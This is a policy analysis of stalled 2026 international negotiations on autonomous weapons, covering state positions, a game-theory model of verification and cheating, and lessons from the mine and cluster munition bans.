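Russia's delegation argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for preventive bans or restrictions, and said the weapons' big advantages can significantly reduce the negative impact of their use. India's delegation did not want rules to hinder legitimate research. These statements reflect a reasonable general argument that duties such as distinction and proportionality have survived many changes of technology because they are not tied to a particular technology.

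Nobody on the other side denies that existing law applies, but Austria's delegation complained that without common rules each country would interpret it in its own way. Suppose one army lets a drone search for ten minutes and another for ten days, and both say that their commanders exercised judgement. Existing law sets no time limit by which to judge between them. Russia wants each state to decide its own forms of human control, which would leave the law without such a limit.

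The ICRC made the same complaint about the experts' report, which in its view recalls general principles without giving developers and users operational guidance. The case for existing law is therefore good if the aim is a legal standard for judging attacks afterwards, but weak if an engineer or a rival state needs to know beforehand what a lawful weapon must be able to do.

### Four separate obstacles

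Disputed definitions used to be one of the main obstacles, and the experts have partly removed it. The American delegation said that agreement on describing the weapons had "long eluded us". The experts found a working definition, but the attempt to start negotiations failed eleven weeks later. Although the definition settles which weapons the talks are about, states still disagree about which of them to ban.

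The weapons' military value is a bigger obstacle to a treaty. Armies want them because they are fast and resist jamming, and Russia's delegation spoke openly of their advantages. Brazil's delegate said in November, according to RBC-Ukraine, that these are no longer weapons of the future and that the rules are already late. As armies come to rely on the weapons, their governments have more reason to refuse a treaty.

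Governments may also fear that their rivals would cheat on a treaty while they obeyed it. A related fear appears in the title of The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). But none of the delegations that resisted a treaty in the September debate said that rivals would cheat. Türkiye came closest when it insisted that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share source code or training data, which some inspections would need.

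States have become warier even of non-binding commitments. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed.

The veto lets a single state block a protocol over any one of these objections. Even though a state can decline to join, it has a reason to block a protocol that it expects to create new customary law or make its weapons look disreputable. Customary law grows out of what states generally do and accept as law, and it can bind a state that has signed nothing. Türkiye's delegation stated that its consent to the experts' text did not recognise any such custom.

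Some states that want regulation also defend the consensus rule. Singapore's delegation called a binding instrument the "gold standard", but said it would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join.

### When verification changes the best choice

A simple game shows how military value and fear of cheating interact. States A and B have both promised to give up autonomous weapons, and each can comply or secretly keep some. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

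| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A cheats | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

States A and B both prefer a working ban, which is worth 3 to each, to an arms race, which is worth 1 to each. Without verification, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating instead of 3, and if B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and end up in an arms race.

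Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheating state with probability p, early enough for the other state to build its own weapons. A state that is caught gets 1 instead of 4. If B complies, cheating gives A an average of 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. When p is greater than one third, this is less than the 3 that A gets by complying, so even inspectors who would miss half of all cheats can make complying the better choice.

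A's decision still depends on how likely it thinks B is to comply. If B cheats, complying gives A an average of p, while cheating gives it 1. A should therefore comply if it puts the chance that B will comply above (1 − p) ÷ 2p. Good verification can greatly reduce the trust that rivals need. With a detection rate of 40 per cent, A needs to be 75 per cent sure that B will comply, but with a rate of 90 per cent, it needs to be only about 6 per cent sure.

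But suppose A leads in the technology and expects to do well in an arms race, so that it values an arms race at 3.5 and the ban still at only 3. Even perfect inspections would not deter A from cheating, because it would rather be caught than comply, and it will probably refuse to sign. At the other extreme, if A is better off without the weapons whatever B does, it will comply without inspections.

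Inspections may also fail to deter cheating if they come too late. Suppose inspectors catch A only after its secret weapons have won a battle, and being caught late still leaves A with 3.5. A then does better by cheating than by complying, however reliable the inspectors are. Altmann's recorder has this weakness, because inspectors read its records months after an attack. It works better where a government values its reputation or the treaty more than one success on the battlefield.

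The game leaves out domestic politics, alliances and states that would obey a humanitarian rule even if their enemies did not, but it helps explain the positions taken in 2026. If Russia and the United States value the weapons as highly as A does in the 3.5 example, better verification would not bring them into a treaty unless they first came to want the weapons less. If their preferences are closer to those in the original table, a tested method of verification could matter a great deal. Their public statements that the weapons are useful and existing law is sufficient fit the 3.5 example better, but diplomats don't always give their governments' real reasons.

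### How often states do without oversight

States have signed many arms control agreements that nobody checks. The 128 agreements that Wan and colleagues studied date from 1817 to 2021 and come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The researchers distinguished four levels of oversight:

- Verified compliance: an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report.
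- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody verifies it.
- Consultation: members can raise concerns, but no binding mechanism follows.
- None.

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight. Wan and colleagues call this a political choice because it is too common to be an accident. They fear that military AI will follow the same course as biological weapons. States signed a ban on those weapons but kept reporting voluntary, and in 2001 major powers blocked an attempt to add verification.

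The figure comes from a two-day research event in April 2026. A heading in the published account applies it to "all regulated weapons", but the researchers counted agreements, so a small deal between two neighbours counts as much as a treaty with more than a hundred members. They also classified what the agreements provide for, but did not measure whether states obeyed them. The figure is therefore good evidence that a lack of verification need not prevent a treaty, but it does not show how well such treaties work.

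### Lasers, mines and cluster bombs

Bans without inspectors have had very different results. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has largely held, and China, Russia and the United States have joined it.

These niche weapons were close to the case in the game where a state complies unwatched, because armies lost little by giving them up. The ban was also narrow. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. The CCW experts instead define autonomous weapons by what they can do. That closes a loophole, but it also covers many weapons that armies already value, so a treaty would have to regulate most of them rather than ban them.

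After disappointing talks in the CCW, governments banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside it. In October 1996 Canada invited other states to return and sign a complete ban on the mines by the end of 1997, and 122 states signed that December. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and states adopted the text in May 2008. According to Wan and colleagues, that process differed from the CCW in that states accepted the goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes, and included civil society groups. In November 2026, by contrast, Stop Killer Robots complained that the CCW had shut such groups out of many discussions.

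Treaties can be negotiated quickly. Both bans took less than a year and a half, although the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. It would be rash to promise that, within 15 months, engineers could build software that recognises a surrendering soldier. But the main military powers, China, Russia and the United States, have joined neither ban, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues believe that the ban on these weapons has still damaged the reputation of states that use them, though they do not measure the damage.

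Several conditions behind these bans also exist for autonomous weapons. A large majority of states wants rules, an organised campaign supports them, and the General Assembly could start negotiations without the consensus that the CCW requires. Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible forum before the conference, and Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW.

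Evidence of violations is harder to obtain for autonomous weapons than for landmines and cluster munitions. Someone who finds a mine or an unexploded bomblet can photograph it, and experts can often identify the model. But the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person ordered its last attack. Without such evidence, campaigners would find it difficult to shame an army, which is the main way the landmine and cluster munition bans affect states that never joined them.

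A treaty without the major powers would also achieve less at first than the mine ban did. Many states that signed the mine ban owned mines, so they destroyed stockpiles and cleared fields even though Russia and the United States stayed out. Few of the states most eager to ban autonomous weapons build them. Their treaty could still keep them from buying such weapons as prices fall, which would deny manufacturers part of the market. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has the best chance of working this way, because fewer armies depend on such weapons than on missile defences.

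States might leave a treaty if a threatening neighbour never joined it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which has never joined it.
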